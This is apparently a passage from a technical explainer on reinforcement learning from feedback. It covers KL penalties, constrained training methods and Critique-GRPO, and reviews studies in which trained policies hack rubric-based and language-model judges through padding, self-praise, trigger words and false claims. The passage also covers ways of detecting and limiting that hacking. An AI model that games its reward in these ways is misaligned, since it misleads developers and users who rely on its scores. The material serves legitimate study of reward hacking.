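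If the optimal policy under the penalty would still exploit the judge, the penalty probably helped by slowing the policy down, and the result depends on how long training lasted. Liu and colleagues' full runs took about 120 hours on 32 graphics processors, while one of Ackermann and colleagues' runs with gradient regularisation took 84 minutes on eight. Ackermann and colleagues used much smaller models and newer processors, so the difference in training was smaller than these times suggest, but probably still large. The policies that fooled the gold judge made their rapid gains only after at least 700 steps, so a shorter run might not have revealed the problem.

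The published data can't separate the effects of run length, effective penalty and task, because neither paper varied them one at a time. Continuing the KL-penalised mathematics runs for several times as long would test the role of run length. Repeating Liu and colleagues' sweep without dividing by the standard deviation would test the role of the effective penalty. In both experiments, researchers would need to report the divergence each policy reached.

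### How much depends on the judge

So far, using a better judge has reduced exploitation more clearly than adding a KL penalty has. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared training with a weak judge and training with a strong one on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should mention. The judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the met criteria's share of the total weight.

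The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge was gpt-oss-120b, which agreed with the panel on 92% of both. The researchers used the panel only to check results. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured exploitation using the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 training iterations earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight and all three members reject 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

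| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rate itself probably overstates exploitation, because some new credits are random mistakes by the judge, not something the policy learned to obtain. Its rise during training is better evidence. On HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge at about the same rate as the smaller policy.

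Mahmoud and colleagues describe the training as standard GRPO and don't give the KL coefficient $\beta$ in their main account. They say that all four runs had identical hyperparameters apart from the judge, so a KL penalty can't explain the difference between judges. The experiment doesn't show whether adding or strengthening the penalty would have helped with the weak judge.

They did find another use for a KL divergence, as a warning sign. At each checkpoint they put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses per question, and measured how much less likely those responses were without the rubric. This estimates the divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and without it. The divergence shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking in the middle of training, within 100 steps of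 the peak in the panel's scores. The judge's own scores gave no such warning, because they kept rising until about the end.

A strong judge also can't correct a poor rubric. When the panel of three models used the rubric, it preferred the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points and lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving out something undesirable. The policy had learned to write long answers that covered more of the rubric's items and contained more false claims.

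### Which flaws a policy finds first

Real judges have many flaws at once, which makes it hard to see why a policy exploits one and not another. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CHERRL, a test environment that adds a known flaw to the judge. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scores each response against a rubric. A second copy adds 0.5 to the training reward if the response has a chosen feature, such as particular words, a certain format, expressions of good wishes or praise for itself. The score without the bonus serves as the gold measure, although it also comes from a language model.

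The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each of the four flaws on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of health questions. The policy exploited the flaw in six of the eight combinations, but it began doing so anywhere from step 68 to step 478. On the general instructions, it began exploiting the bonus for particular words at step 116, for format at step 301 and for self-praise at step 478.

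Exploitation began earlier for features that were more strongly associated with good answers at the start of training. Over the first 60 steps, Wang and colleagues compared the odds of finding each feature in successful responses with the odds in unsuccessful ones. The ratio was 1.09 for particular words, 0.86 for format and 0.53 for self-praise. The order was the same on the health questions, where features with higher ratios were also exploited earlier. When a feature tends to appear in good answers, ordinary training makes it more common even without the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible.

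The researchers suspect that two of the combinations showed no exploitation because the feature was too rare in that kind of text for the policy to discover the bonus in the time available. GRPO can reinforce a feature only if at least one response in a group has it. With eight responses per group, a feature found in 1% of responses appears in about 8% of groups, and one found in 0.01% of responses appears in fewer than one group in a thousand.

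The policies that had exploited a flaw on the general instructions became worse at following instructions. They scored between 23.7% and 27.3% on a strict instruction-following test, compared with 33.3% for a policy trained without the flaw and 31.7% for the original model. On Arena-Hard, where another language model is the judge, the self-praising policy scored slightly higher than the original, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have missed the problem.

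Wang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with rubrics as maximising a KL-regularised objective, but their description of the experimental set-up gives no value for $\beta$, and their runs compare different flaws rather than different penalties. Their results still suggest a weakness in the KL penalty, because it mainly deters rare features, which training takes longest to discover anyway, and does little against common ones, which are easy to find.

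## What other constraints have been tried?

A KL penalty treats all unusual text alike, but judges also make many of their errors on ordinary text. Researchers have therefore tried limiting other quantities, as in the chi-squared penalty and gradient regularisation described earlier. Other methods limit the score, the harm in the responses or the distance between responses inside the reward model, and some adjust the limit as the policy improves.

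### A target for every score

If the gold reward peaks at a certain proxy reward, a developer could aim for that proxy reward and no more. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, training GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. The reward had two components. METEOR measures how closely the model's wording matches the line a person wrote, and a classifier checks whether the two lines have the same intent, such as asking or informing. In place of human ratings, the researchers averaged several other measures of wording and variety.

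"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" defines a reward component's *proxy point* as the score beyond which the component stops tracking quality. The paper finds these points by training policies on one component at a time without a KL penalty. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell. It then fits a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both component scores. Because the two components are correlated, the surface's highest point differed from the pair of separate peaks, and it made a better target. This method needs a trusted evaluation, because the component scores alone don't reveal their proxy points.

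Their best method reverses the usual roles of reward and penalty. It keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding each component's average at its target $\tau_i$:

$$\min_\pi\ D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i]=\tau_i .$$

Each component has a Lagrange multiplier $\xi_i$, which training adjusts alongside the policy:

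$$\xi_i\leftarrow\xi_i+\eta\,\big(\tau_i-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i]\big).$$

The component's weight in the next policy update is $\tanh\xi_i$, which lies between −1 and 1. As an illustration, suppose the target for intent is 0.48, the current average is 0.44, the multiplier $\xi_i$ is 0.50 and the step size $\eta$ is 5. The multiplier rises by $5\times0.04$ to 0.70, and the weight rises from 0.46 to 0.60. If the policy then overshoots and stays at 0.50, each update subtracts 0.10 from the multiplier. After eight updates the multiplier and the weight are both about −0.10, so training now pushes the intent score down. The researchers also tried a version that requires each score only to reach its target. In that version the weights can't go below zero, and the intent score drifted past its proxy point.

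The version with exact targets finished with a better evaluation score than PPO with fixed weights, although the researchers had used ten earlier runs to tune each method. It also held up better when they trained three times as long. Moving the targets 10% up or down made the results worse, so the proxy points have to be fairly accurate. To avoid the ten earlier runs, the researchers tried a single run of twice the usual length, with periodic evaluations, and let a search procedure adjust the targets as it went. This also worked well, but they caution that with only two components the search started close to a good answer.

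With one reward model and an unbounded multiplier, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\xi r(y)}$, which is the KL-penalised optimum with $\beta=1/\xi$. A reward target therefore can't produce any policy that a well-chosen KL penalty couldn't, but it responds differently to a faulty score. In the earlier three-response example, a target of 0.776 gives the same policy as $\beta=0.1$, with C at 50%. If the scorer then raises C's reward from 1.0 to 2.0, C's share rises to nearly 100% under a fixed $\beta$ and to 51% under a fixed KL budget. Under the fixed target it *falls* to about 17%, because fewer of the overrated responses are needed to reach the required average. This protection is partial, since those 17% of responses still exploit the error. A target also holds back a policy whose score rises because its answers have actually improved.

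### A cap on harm

In 2023 Josef Dai and colleagues proposed Safe RLHF, which separates helpfulness from harm. One model learns a reward $r$ from people's choices of the more helpful response, and another learns a cost $c$ from their choices of the more harmful one. Training then solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le d .$$

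PPO maximises $r-\lambda c$ with the usual KL penalty, and the multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost exceeds $d$ and falls otherwise. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this objective, testing a new algorithm on it with published 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models. It also sets an upper limit on $\lambda$, which keeps training stable but would leave a cost cap unenforced if enforcing it required a higher $\lambda$.

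A limit on the *average* cost still allows some high-cost responses. If 95% of responses have a cost of −1 and 5% have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, which satisfies a cap of zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that the stricter alternative, a cost below zero for every possible response, is hard to enforce with a neural network. It also criticises Safe RLHF for the memory and computation needed to train three models, and proposes a variant of DPO instead.

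The cost model is also a proxy, and the policy can exploit its errors. The optimum under the cap is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$, so underrating a response's cost by $\delta$ has the same effect as overrating its reward by $\lambda\delta$. With $\lambda=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, a harmful phrasing whose cost is underrated by 0.7 gains 1.4 units of reward, enough to offset 14 nats of divergence. By the earlier calculation, that would let a one-in-a-million phrasing make up much of the policy's output. A cap that is hard to meet makes the problem worse, because $\lambda$ keeps rising and increases the gain from exploiting the cost model's errors.

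The policy can also meet the cap by being useless. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, say that Safe RLHF often produces harmless but unhelpful responses, and that it is more complex and less stable than ordinary training. Their alternative aims for the same constrained optimum in two stages. With a safety score $g$ in place of the cost, the optimum is

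$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}_{\text{first stage}}\ e^{\lambda g(y)/\beta}.$$

The first stage finds the usual KL-penalised optimum for the reward. The second starts from that policy, uses it as the new reference model and optimises safety with a KL penalty of $\beta/\lambda$. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, a developer could start with safety instead.

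Suppose response C in the three-response example is unsafe, with $g=0$, and the other two are safe, with $g=1$. The first stage at $\beta=0.1$ raises C from 1% to 50%. With $\lambda=0.3$, the second stage multiplies the probabilities of A and B by $e^3$, or about 20, which leaves C at 5% after renormalising. One stage with the combined reward $r+0.3g$ gives the same probabilities. Wachi and colleagues stress that the result holds only for reverse KL, so it wouldn't carry over to the forward penalty that GRPO's usual code applies.

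Each stage can use DPO or a similar method, with no separate reward or cost model, and the two datasets needn't share any prompts. Wachi and colleagues report that the resulting 7-billion-parameter model was both more helpful and more harmless than one trained with Safe RLHF. However, the theory assumes the right $\lambda$ is known, and neither stage adjusts it, so a developer has to try several values or merge the weights of different models to get one in between. The second stage also shares DPO's weakness that the loss doesn't account for responses outside the dataset.

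*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also removes the learned multiplier. It keeps Safe RLHF's reinforcement learning but applies a penalty with a fixed weight, $\lambda\max(0,\bar c-d)$, where $\bar c$ is the batch's average cost and $d$ is the cap below which the penalty is zero. If $\lambda$ is at least as large as the multiplier that the constrained optimum needs, the two approaches have the same optimum, so choosing too large a $\lambda$ is safe in theory. In a noisy training run, however, a very large $\lambda$ would probably make the penalty switch on and off abruptly from batch to batch.

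### Caps in GRPO

GRPO complicates constrained training because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The simplest way to include safety is a fixed weighted sum of rewards. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave equal weight to scores for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and used neither a cap nor a KL penalty. The safety score of a 0.5-billion-parameter model rose from 0.42 to 0.70. But the same reward model supplied both the training reward and these scores, so the policy could have produced the same rise by exploiting the reward model.

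*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed weights with caps on how often the policy may break each rule. Each rule has a yes-or-no test, and the developer chooses an acceptable rate of violations, such as 1%, which is much easier than choosing a threshold on a learned cost. The weights on the reward and the rules always add up to 1, and a rule's weight grows while the policy exceeds that rule's cap.

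The paper's main finding is that a program should standardise the reward and each rule separately, as Girgis and colleagues do, and then combine the results. If it instead combines the reward and the violations into one score and divides by that score's standard deviation, the divisor depends on the current weights. Raising the weight on one rule can then change how strongly training enforces another.

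For a judge, this solution has a drawback. In the group below, the reward and a single rule each have a weight of 0.5.

| Response | Judge's score | Breaks the rule | Advantage if combined first | Advantage if standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | No | 0.59 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.80 | No | 0.57 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | No | 0.57 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | Yes | −1.73 | −1.15 |

Combining first trains the policy to avoid the violation, and the difference of 0.01 between the judge's scores has almost no effect. Standardising first gives that difference as much influence as the violation. This makes the weights mean the same thing in every group, but it also amplifies the judge's noise. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't exactly preserve the original constrained objective.

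They tested it in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava and running low on battery at most 1% of the time. Learning was more stable than when they combined the scores first. They also report better adherence to the constraints in a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task, with equal or better task performance. A program can count such violations exactly, but if a language model judges whether a response breaks a rule, the cap applies only to the violations it detects.

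Others have adapted the idea. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses it to train robots inside a simulated world, with $\beta=0$, so only the safety cost restrains long-run behaviour. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a GRPO variant whose reward is just the negative of the weighted violations, with weights that adjust during training. The method aims for the closest distribution of answers that satisfies the constraints, so the reward has no term for making answers more helpful.

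### Distance inside the reward model

The main argument for a KL penalty is that scores are more reliable on text that resembles the scorer's training data, but the penalty measures distance from the starting policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures this resemblance more directly. The method adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the next token in the reward model's training responses. If the policy chooses a token that this output treats as impossible in its context, the whole response counts as unsupported.

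To test this definition, the researchers paired responses from training runs with the initial model's responses and used a gold model to judge which was better. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses but only 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. Their method assigns unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged, so the policy can move any distance within the supported region. They report that it prevented overoptimisation better than the other methods they tried. However, the proxy still misjudged about a quarter of the pairs with supported responses, and this constraint does not correct those errors.

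Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look at the reward model's internal representation of a response instead. They train the reward model to compress each response into a short list of numbers, the *latent* representation. It should keep whatever predicts human preferences and discard the rest, and the reward depends only on this list. For a response with latent representation $h$, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance

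$$D^2=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the representations of the starting model's responses. The formula measures distance in standard deviations, after allowing for correlations. Suppose there are two uncorrelated latent features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. A response 2 units from the mean along the first feature has a distance of 2, while a response just 1 unit away along the second has a distance of 5.

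If the starting model's representations follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least that large occurring by chance. With two features, this probability is $e^{-D^2/2}$, or 14% for the first response and about 4 in a million for the second. Miao and colleagues flag responses whose probability is below a threshold such as 1%, and use the share of flagged responses to monitor training. A 1% threshold would also flag about 1% of the starting model's own responses, so only a share well above that suggests exploitation. During training, they also penalise large distances by lowering the reward.

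This penalty misses different things from a KL penalty. It gives the policy more freedom in wording, because it doesn't penalise an unusually worded answer whose latent representation is ordinary. An exploit has to change the latent representation to change the reward, but the representation can stay within the normal range. If the reward model overrates length, a policy could make every response two standard deviations longer than average without any being flagged in the two-feature example. Testing responses one at a time would miss this large shift in the average.

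Miao and colleagues found that exploitative responses were consistently outliers across four language models and fifteen datasets. GPT-4 had labelled which responses were exploitative, so the finding depends on the accuracy of its labels. The method also needs access to the internal representation of a specially trained reward model. An ordinary language-model judge would need a comparable representation, and its written grade might not depend only on that representation.

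### Correcting the policy's responses

A reference model can also be useful as an editor. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, show the frozen starting model both the prompt and the policy's response. They ask it to copy the response word for word if it is correct, and otherwise to change as little as possible. The policy then trains on the corrected version $a'$ as well as on its own reward, through the extra loss

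$$-w\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a'_t\mid \text{prompt},\,a'_{<t}),$$

where $w$ is a small weight. A confident policy incurs almost no loss on text that the refiner has copied unchanged, so the constraint mainly acts from the first correction onwards. The program uses a correction only if it scores higher than the original response.

In one example, the policy's program had an indexing error and failed its tests, so it received a reward of −0.3. The refiner fixed the faulty line, which raised the reward to 1.0. In training runs on dialogue and programming with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward kept climbing with the refiner, levelled off with a KL penalty and collapsed with neither. The KL divergence also kept rising with the refiner, as intended. These runs favour the refiner somewhat, because Ma and colleagues raised the learning rate until training with a default KL penalty began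 to collapse. They then tuned the KL penalty and used the same settings for the refiner.

A harder comparison used a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model trained with DAPO, both with and without the refiner. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 11.6 | 36.2 | 40.2 | 25.2 |
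| DAPO | 18.0 | 15.9 | 39.4 | 43.9 | 29.3 |
| DAPO with refiner | 20.7 | 19.9 | 44.4 | 46.8 | 33.0 |

The refiner's gain over DAPO is 3.7 points, or about 13%. Ma and colleagues report it as 30.8%, but that is roughly the gain over the untrained model. Their settings list a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the DAPO runs, although DAPO normally has no KL penalty, so a weaker penalty may account for some of the difference. Training with the refiner took 26.3 hours, compared with 17.8 for DAPO.

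The filter would be a serious problem if the score came from a judge. In the train-ticket example, a good refiner would delete the invented clause and the padding, the judge would lower the score, and the program would discard the correction. Corrections that added more of the errors the judge rewards would pass. Without the filter, however, the refiner sometimes made good responses worse in Ma and colleagues' tests, especially late in training. The filter needs a more reliable score than the one the policy is exploiting. Unit tests come close to providing one in programming, but in the dialogue runs the same reward model trained the policy, filtered the corrections and produced the reported scores.

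### Pulling towards two models

As training moves the old policy away from the starting model, a policy that has to stay near both has less and less room. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, therefore put both limits into one penalty with an adjustable balance $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[A]-\beta\Big(\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+(1-\alpha)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\Big).$$

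This is equivalent to a single penalty towards a blend of the two models proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{old}}^{1-\alpha}$. The blend changes as training proceeds, but it always includes the starting model.

How far it can move follows from applying the formula repeatedly. If the rewards stay fixed and every round reaches its optimum, the policy after $m$ rounds is proportional to

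$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^m}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

As $m$ grows, the fraction approaches $1/\alpha$, so the process ends where an ordinary KL penalty of $\alpha\beta$ would. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, C makes up 1.6% of the output after one round, 17% after ten and 50% in the limit, which is also its share under a fixed penalty of 0.1. So the blend mostly changes the path, allowing small, steady steps towards a policy that a weak penalty would also permit. At $\alpha=0$, however, the method resets the reference model every round and the total drift has no limit.

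He and colleagues' algorithm, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), turns the objective into supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own responses. Each response has the weight

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}e^{A(y)/\beta},$$

with an upper limit of 20 to stop single responses from dominating. In their main ablations $\alpha$ was 0.1 and $\beta$ was 0.05. At these values, a response one standard deviation above average has an advantage factor of $e^{20}$, about 500 million, so the upper limit applies. The first factor could bring the weight below 20 only if the old policy made the response $e^{170}$ times likelier than the starting model did. The pull towards the starting model must therefore act mainly through responses close to the average. It does still have an effect, because at $\alpha=0$ the researchers saw reward hacking. The responses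 became needlessly long, and 8% of them lacked the token that marks their end.

To test DAR, He and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. A GPT model then compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's. The table gives win rates averaged over the three tasks.

| Training judge and evaluator | PPO | GRPO | DAR |
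|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B, then GPT-4 Turbo | 78.8% | 85.2% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, then GPT-5.1 | 65.0% | 75.2% | 82.6% |

In the first row, most of DAR's lead over GRPO comes from summarisation, where its win rate was 98.3% against GRPO's 83.0%. On harmlessness the two were practically equal. These figures are for each method's best checkpoint, so they leave out any later fall in quality, which a test of overoptimisation needs to measure. He et al. also report a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence, but they measured DAR's divergence with the blended penalty, which includes the distance to a recent copy of the policy. At the same distance from the starting model, this measure gives a smaller number.

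In a separate experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, DAR scored 8.54 on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, against 8.43 for GRPO. DAR's answers were 13% shorter, so padding at least can't explain its higher score.

### Requirements, costs and evaluation

These methods replace the choice of $\beta$ with other choices, some of which are harder.

| Method | What the developer needs first | Main extra cost |
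|---|---|---|
| Targets for reward components | A trusted evaluation that locates each peak | Ten earlier runs, or one run of double length |
| Safe RLHF | Human choices about harm, and a cap on average cost | A cost model and a multiplier |
| Stepwise alignment | Data on helpfulness and safety, and a value for $\lambda$ | A second stage for each $\lambda$ tried |
| Constrained GRPO | A test for each rule, and an acceptable rate of violations | Running the tests |
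| Latent-space penalty | A reward model with a suitable latent representation | Training that model |
| Online refiner | A capable editor, and a score good enough to filter its corrections | 48% more training time |
| DAR | Values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | Little beyond an ordinary KL penalty |

The limit in Constrained GRPO is the most natural to set, since a developer can say what share of rule-breaking is acceptable without knowing anything about the judge. Setting targets for reward components takes the most knowledge, because the developer has to measure overoptimisation to find the peaks before preventing it. A developer with a trusted evaluation could instead stop an ordinary run at its best checkpoint, so targets are most useful when a reward has several components that peak at different times.

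The evaluations differ in how independent they are of training. Moskovitz and colleagues used the same measure to set the targets and to assess the results, so their results show that the method reaches a known optimum, but not that people want that optimum. Dai and colleagues used a separate gold model, which has the limits described earlier. He and colleagues come closest to testing judge exploitation, because they trained against one language-model judge and evaluated with another from a different company. However, the invented refusals described earlier fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so a second judge may share the first one's errors. Persuasive text can't raise scores on Ma and colleagues' programming benchmarks, but the training reward in those runs also came from tests. None of these studies combines a reward from a language-model judge with a check that doesn't rely on any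 language model.

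## How does critique-guided group-relative optimisation work?

Critique-guided group-relative optimisation adds written feedback to GRPO. When the policy answers a question incorrectly, a critic (another language model or a simple program) comments on the response, and the policy writes a refinement. If the refinement succeeds, training adds it to the group as another response. This addresses a limitation of GRPO, which gets no training signal from a question when every response in the group is wrong.

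Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, measured how often this happens. They trained three Qwen models with GRPO on 4,000 mathematics problems, then sampled four responses to each training problem from each model's best checkpoint. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model still failed all four attempts on 29% of the problems. The model's validation accuracy levelled off at about 45% after 120 steps, even with eight times as many problems.

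The researchers then returned the failed responses to the policy with one of three kinds of critique. A *bare verdict* only marks the solution as incorrect. A *verdict with the answer* adds the known final answer. A *step-by-step critique*, written by GPT-4o, points out errors in the solution and ends with a verdict. The last three columns show the share of the persistently failed problems that the policy then solved at least once.

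| Model after GRPO | Failed all four attempts | Bare verdict | Verdict with answer | Step-by-step critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.1% | 7.1% | 6.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.2% | 11.2% | 12.2% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 8.7% | 10.7% | 20.0% |

Zhang and colleagues explain the advantage of detailed critiques by counting the attempts a policy might need to find the right solution. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with ten options, and only one combination is right. If the policy receives only a score for the whole solution, it may have to try all 10 billion combinations. A critique that identifies the first wrong step lets the policy fix one step at a time, in about 100 tries, and a critique that also supplies the correction reduces this to about ten. This reasoning depends on the critique being right and the policy following it. In one published failure,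 the critique gave the correct maximum of an expression, 10/3, but the policy repeated its wrong answer of 105/32.

### One training step

Their algorithm, Critique-GRPO, works as follows with the default settings.

1. The old policy writes seven responses to a question.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The critic writes a critique of each response, and has to try again if its verdict contradicts the program's.
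3. If at least one response is correct, the update uses the seven responses as they are. If all seven are wrong, the old policy refines each of them with the help of its critique.
4. The program scores the refinements, and training keeps one of them, choosing a correct one if there is any.
5. The advantages are the rewards minus the average of the joint group, without division by the standard deviation.
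6. The optimiser updates the policy on the joint group.

The paper's pseudocode differs in the third step, because it refines every response whether or not the group contains a correct one.

In a group of seven failures and one correct refinement, the average reward is 1/8, so each failure has an advantage of −0.125 and the refinement has 0.875. If the refinement fails too, all the advantages are zero and the critique has no effect on training. The update doesn't train the policy to read or write critiques, so critiques affect training only through the refinements they produce.

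The eight advantages add up to zero, but the refinement still dominates the update because the objective averages the initial responses and the refinements separately, then adds the two averages. Before the adjustment described next, the one refinement contributes 0.875, while the seven failures together contribute 0.125.

### Learning the refinement as a first answer

The policy writes the refinement after seeing the question, its failed response and the critique. The update then raises the refinement's probability as a response to the question *alone*, because the finished model won't have a critique when it answers a user. This can also teach the policy to mention a critique that doesn't exist. One published refinement, for example, begins by promising to address the issues raised in the critique, and a policy that learned this text as a first answer would make the same promise.

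Many of the refinement's tokens may also be unlikely without the critique. If the critique recommends a particular formula, the policy may name that formula with a probability of 0.8 after reading the critique but only 0.01 after reading the question. Critique-GRPO gives such tokens extra weight. In place of the usual probability ratio, it uses a *shaping function* of the token's current probability $x$, given the question and the preceding tokens:

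$$f(x)=\frac{x}{x+\gamma},\qquad f'(x)=\frac{\gamma}{(x+\gamma)^2},$$

with $\gamma=0.1$. If the objective used $x$ itself, the slope would be 1 everywhere. With the shaping function, the slope is 8.3 at a probability of 0.01 and 0.1 at a probability of 0.9. Since $\nabla x=x\,\nabla\log x$, the gradient of the shaped term is

$$\nabla f(x)=\frac{\gamma x}{(x+\gamma)^2}\,\nabla\log x.$$

The last two columns compare the weight on $\nabla\log x$ with and without shaping.

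| Token's probability $x$ | $f(x)$ | Slope $f'(x)$ | Weight without shaping | Weight with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.139 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.250 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 8.3 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 9.8 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

The weight is greatest at $x=\gamma$, so the function gives the most weight to tokens that are unlikely but plausible under the policy. A token with a probability of 0.001 gets about ten times the weight it would have without shaping, but only a twenty-fifth of the maximum.

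Zhang and colleagues say that the function also strongly penalises unfamiliar mistakes in incorrect refinements, but their formula doesn't seem to do this. It replaces the ratio in GRPO's clipping rule with $f(x)$. At the common value $\varepsilon=0.2$, the rule then stops penalising a token once $f(x)$ is below 0.8, so unfamiliar tokens, those with a probability below 0.4, receive no penalty. This makes little difference with the default settings, because an incorrect refinement joins a group only when everything else in it has also failed, and its advantage is then zero.

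### Removing the KL penalty

Critique-GRPO has no KL penalty, because Zhang and colleagues wanted to permit large moves towards refinements that the starting model would rarely write.

Several features of the algorithm still slow the drift. Clipping can limit each update on the initial responses, although it never restrains a correct refinement, because $f(x)$ can't exceed 0.91. The seven initial responses also steady the policy. When the researchers used fewer of them per refinement, the policy's output suddenly became more random late in training and its performance fell. Refinements become less frequent as the policy improves, because fewer groups fail completely, and the shaping function gives little weight to tokens that the policy almost never produces. The learning rate was also low, at one millionth, and the runs lasted 300 or 400 steps.

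None of them caps the policy's total distance from the starting model. On-policy training tends to stay close to that model even without a penalty, but this applies less here because the policy wrote the refinements in response to a different prompt. Zhang and colleagues track the policy's randomness and response length, but not its KL divergence, so we don't know how far it moved.

Removing the KL penalty may not have been necessary. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta=0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the optimal policy would produce about 72,000 correct solutions for every incorrect one. A penalty of that size might slow learning, but it wouldn't outweigh the reward for learning the solution.

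The published ablation adds the changes one at a time for Qwen2.5-7B-Base. The score is the average accuracy over eight tests, in per cent.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.18 |
| KL penalty removed | 42.66 |
| One randomly chosen refinement added | 43.26 |
| Correct refinements preferred | 43.95 |
| Shaping function added | 47.08 |

Zhang and colleagues credit removing the KL penalty with a gain of 1.5 points. But all eight test scores they report for this change are identical to those of their Dr. GRPO baseline, which also drops the division by standard deviation and by response length, so the gain could come from any of the three changes. No run combined critiques with a KL penalty, so the ablation can't show whether the method requires removing it. The refinements added only 1.3 points without the shaping function, which gives more weight to their unlikely tokens.

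Critique-GRPO has a clearer effect on *entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell almost to zero in the GRPO run, and did the same with Dr. GRPO after about 150 steps. Critique-GRPO kept it higher, with peaks during the first 200 steps that Zhang and colleagues attribute to refinements that were very different from the initial responses.

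High entropy doesn't by itself indicate success. Qwen3-8B had higher entropy when a weaker model wrote the refinements than when it criticised and refined its own responses, but its average accuracy was lower, at 65.6% against 68.1%. When the researchers swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques, entropy exploded and performance fell.

### Results by model

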